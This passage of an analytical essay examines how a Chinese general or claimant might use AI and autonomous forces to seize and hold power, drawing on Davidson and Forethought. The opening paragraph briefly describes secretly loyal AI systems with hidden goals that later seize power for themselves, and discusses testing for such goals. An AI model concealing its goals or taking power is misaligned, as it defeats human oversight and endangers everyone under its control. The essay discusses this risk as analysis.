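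A claimant might give weapons to an AI that he wrongly believed was reliable. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a coup could then succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power for themselves. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that this risk should deter plotters, since anyone who can build a secretly loyal system should worry that it has hidden goals of its own. Davidson is not convinced, because the builders might be able to check the system with tests it had never been trained to pass. But he agrees that fear of losing control would hold a plotter back, since the plotter would probably have to deploy AI faster than others. That fear might be weaker in a succession crisis, because a claimant who expected to go to prison if he lost would have less reason to be careful.

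*China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (Political Wire, 2025) excerpts a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was taking extraordinary steps to control AI because it could threaten Communist Party rule. One worry was that chatbots might lead people to question the Party. Rules about what a chatbot may say, however, do little to stop a senior official from misusing a military system. Party committees and commissars might stop a general from doing so, but they would have no such power over a recognised chairman, and they could be divided if two people claimed the post.

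### From choosing a leader to ruling the country

A general might decide overnight who leads China, but governing the country would take years of cooperation from officials, companies and the police. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread discontent. The officers could not make the country work, even though they could force people to accept a new leader. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who refused to cooperate.

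Today's AI could not run the civilian government for a Chinese general. It can draft documents and search records, but civil servants still have to decide who receives money, inspect factories and deal with angry villagers. Much of the data it would need also belongs to ministries and local governments. A general who used AI to draft a national budget would still need the finance ministry to pay out the money.

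Large autonomous forces could guard buildings and break up protests, which would make it easier for a military ruler to ignore public anger. He could stay in power while unpopular for longer than Ghana's officers did. But the machines would not run hospitals or collect taxes, and he would still need an economy to pay for them.

AI that surpassed human experts could replace many more people. Forethought expects it to do most office work and, with robots, physical work as well. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 after mass production, but says robots need significant technical progress before they can match humans at every task. Even then, China would need civilian factories to build a great many of them. In a crisis that lasted a few weeks, a general would need robots that were already in place, and the leader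 he wanted to replace would probably have put them there.

AI could also help a ruler persuade people, but that would not necessarily make him legitimate. A general who ruled in his own name would show his officers that the Party no longer controlled the army, and another general could use the same argument against him. If he tried to replace his officers with machines to prevent this, the officers might notice before he had finished.

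The police could resist him more easily than a crowd could, by withholding camera records or working slowly. AI companies could refuse to send engineers or new models. Soldiers could still use the models they had already downloaded and arrest a few executives, so resistance would matter little in the first days and much more after several months.

Police chiefs and company heads would also watch each other, just as commanders do in a coup. An executive who expected every other company to comply would have little reason to refuse and go to prison. If the general convinced them all that he had already won, they might keep the systems running for him even though together they could have stopped him. Davidson hopes that people who still have some power in autocracies will see the danger early and outmanoeuvre the head of state, though he admits that it sometimes feels hopeless. In China, that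 would mean limiting who can command autonomous forces before the army has many of them, but only Xi can currently approve such limits.

A general who won power with AI would soon face the same threat from his own side. His deputies and technicians would know how he had done it, and some would control the machines he relied on. Only the most advanced AI might let him replace them too. Until then, his best chance of staying in power would be to lead the Party himself, as Jaruzelski did in Poland, because Party officials already run the ministries, the police and the bodies that supervise companies.
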